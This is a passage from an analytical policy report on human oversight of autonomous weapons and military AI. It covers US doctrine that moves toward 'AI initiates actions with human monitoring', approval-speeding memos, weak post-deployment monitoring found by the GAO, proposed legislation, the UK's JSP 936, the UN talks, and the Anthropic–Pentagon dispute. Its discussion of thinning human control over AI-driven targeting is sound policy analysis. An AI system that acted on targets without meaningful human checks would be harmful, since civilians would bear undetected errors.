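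The White House asked for an update by 3 September 2026 that would ensure AI systems respect the chain of command, with a new review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The chain of command concerns who has authority, which is only one of the conditions of intervention. The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

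Bloomberg's main finding was about a separate document, the doctrine US forces follow when choosing targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April but hasn't published it, so the public depends on Bloomberg's quotations. Its chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

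The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation can't replace human thinking. According to NDTV's copy of the report, the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement gives no information about how many errors the human catches.

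### Faster approval and thinner supervision

Hegseth has also tried to shorten the approvals that a weapon needs before troops can use it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the Pentagon issued a "corrected copy" in November, so some of these details may have changed.

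The memo doesn't change the rules for firing. Counting delay as a risk is also reasonable, because troops without a defence against drones may die while officials repeat paperwork. But it is hard to decide what counts as a material change. An official may treat retraining a recogniser as a minor update and see no reason for another review. Many of these weapons defend bases and vehicles, so they are probably exempt from senior review under the directive, which makes the ordinary safety review more important.

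The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, a softer set of rules from a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

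Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also non-binding guidance. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before any weapon that goes through senior review can be fielded. KJZZ reports that the division that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

### What Congress might add

In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697; U.S. Senate, 2026), which would write much of the directive into law. The bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force.

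Several provisions would give people better information. Operators would see whether the data behind the system's output were good enough, not just whether the system was working. The weapon would record target data and operators' actions, so investigators could find out what an operator looked at. The test office would run a central repository of failures and unintended behaviour. If the repository included the errors that operators caught, it would help correct the bias towards famous accidents.

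The bill would also narrow one exemption by requiring senior review of any defensive weapon whose engagement zone includes a densely populated area, such as an air-defence battery beside a city. Reviewers would have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians.

But the provision that deals most directly with the operator is optional. Tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the machine's suggestions. The next subsection lists what tests "shall" include, such as whether programmers can quickly adapt the algorithms to new data. Another section directs officials to coordinate on benchmarks for the combined performance of people and machines, which could eventually lead to a measured miss rate. Changing "may" to "shall" would do more for assurance than the language about ultimate control, because a commander with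 complete authority may still know only what is on the screen.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. That committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority to run its own operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that only the Senate's version contains the provision, so the final act may leave it out. Hegseth has separately ordered plans for a similar command by October 2027. A specialist command might design better trials for crews than a general test organisation. But it would be judging weapons it wanted to field, and the Pentagon's independent test office has lost much of its staff.

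### Britain's JSP 936

British policy is more specific about what the human contributes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers all military AI, including software that only advises. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and requires each project to state where that involvement takes place and who is responsible for the result.

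Projects also have to analyse how they divide functions between people and the AI. The analysis must establish what role people play in keeping the system safe and how the design supports that role. A project that relies on an operator's approval would therefore have to explain what the operator can see that the recogniser can't.

Another paragraph deals with dependence almost directly. Where AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and where they come from, so that it can judge how much the AI influences the decision. Training must help users calibrate their trust in the system and include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team.

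The UK Ministry of Defence also requires bounds on the AI's behaviour, which may limit its location, operating time or functions. The Ministry accepts that a particular decision by a learned system may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. Projects must show that the AI component meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that suits the danger. They must not adopt the AI if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

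These rules call for better evidence about the human than the US directive does, but they still don't require an operator error rate. The performance targets apply to the AI component, and projects "should" identify other sources of information, whereas other duties are a "must". Projects may also tailor requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the added risk. A project could describe the operator's role thoroughly without finding out how well operators perform it.

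British officials have been considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, quotes one official's reason: "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a concern about speed, and it gives no reason to think that British operators catch few errors. JSP 936 applies at every level of autonomy, so its requirements for tests and limits would still hold if ministers made the change. Those tests and limits would then matter more, because there might be no operator to refuse a bad shot.

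### The UN talks

Governments have been meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged them to support and strengthen a draft treaty. Many treaty supporters want to prohibit weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

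Neither phrase specifies a test, and how the weapon is defined may matter more than the adjective. The definition in the expert group's December 2025 draft appears to exclude a weapon that waits for an operator's approval, however cursory the operator's check. Under such a definition, whether the rules apply would depend on the operator's presence, as it does with the US exemption. The group adopted its report in September 2026, but the report isn't a treaty.

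### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a public dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

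The Pentagon insisted on the wording "any lawful use". According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth directed officials on 27 February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department soon signed an agreement with OpenAI that included the wording. The Pentagon's later statements also promised human control over targeting decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier could require human involvement by contract.

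Anthropic's condition concerned weapons with no human involvement. A headquarters that used Anthropic's models to help prepare strikes would meet that condition if officers approved each strike, even if they checked them carelessly. NDTV reports that US forces were using the company's tools in operations against Iran. Reliability is a good reason to keep a person in the decision only if that person can detect the model's mistakes.

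### Should weapons with unforeseeable effects be banned?

People have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the evidence that human oversight is often weak. Human Rights Watch argues for prohibition and regulation. It holds that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, that biased algorithms could harm some groups more than others, and that courts would find it hard to hold an operator or developer responsible for what an opaque machine does.

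The limits of testing and formal verification strengthen the case for a ban. If the operator can't foresee a weapon's effects either, nobody can give a justified assurance about them before the attack, and civilians would bear the risk. A ban would put the burden of proof on the people who want the weapon.

The main objection is that a ban on weapons without human control would be too broad and too narrow. It could prohibit a homing munition with one small warhead over an empty sea, whose worst case is easy to state, while permitting a planner that directs a city's whole defence as long as a commander approves each step. A rule based on foreseeable effects would avoid both problems by restricting weapons whose possible harm nobody can put a limit on, with or without human control. Governments would still have to agree on how much possible harm is acceptable, and inspectors would find a software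 limit much harder to verify than the number of missiles in a silo.

### Can command and testing define human judgment?

Horowitz, who helped rewrite the directive, defends its approach. He argues that people exercise judgment when they design a weapon, test it, set its limits and order its use, and that the law holds commanders responsible throughout. In his view, approving each shot is only one way to exercise judgment, and often a poor one.

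This is consistent with the argument that people should set a weapon's limits before the attack. The approach also requires a programme to produce a tested system, a trained crew and stated limits. It allows useful weapons that a ban would rule out, such as a ship's gun that has to react faster than its crew can.

The directive's weakness is that the same officials who want the weapon decide what "appropriate" means. A department could use the directive to demand trials with planted errors, but if hurried it could accept a short demonstration, grant a waiver and publish nothing. The policy's strength therefore depends on the tests and the people who review them. Publishing a minimum standard for crew trials would answer much of this criticism without revealing how any particular weapon performs.

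### If approval adds little safety, why not remove it?

Supporters of more autonomy can cite the same evidence, since giving an uninformed operator a veto adds delay but little safety. Human approval also isn't always possible. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

Suppose a battery's recogniser labels 1,000 tracks as missiles during a war, and ten of them are friendly jets. Waiting for an operator's approval delays each launch by a few seconds, which lets through three missiles that the battery would otherwise have hit. An operator with an independent source of identification catches nine of the wrong labels, so approval saves nine jets but lets three missiles through. An operator who sees only the label catches one, so approval saves one jet and still lets three missiles through. Each missile could kill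 far more people than the jet carries, so removing the approval step would probably save lives in the second case.

But without operator approval, the battery would shoot down all ten jets. Evidence that an operator is a poor safeguard doesn't show that the machine is safe. A programme that removes approval therefore needs another safeguard, such as a second type of sensor, a tighter engagement zone or a limit on shots. Giving the operator the transponder data might be better still.

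The case for removing approval is also much weaker when delay does little harm, as in a planned strike on a building, where a few more minutes rarely matter. The strike on the school in Minab showed an obvious need for better information. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could help provide it, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and alerting a person to any conflict. That would add automation and make the human check more independent.

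A programme therefore needs the same measurements to remove the operator as to rely on one: how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the crew catches, and what harm the delay causes.
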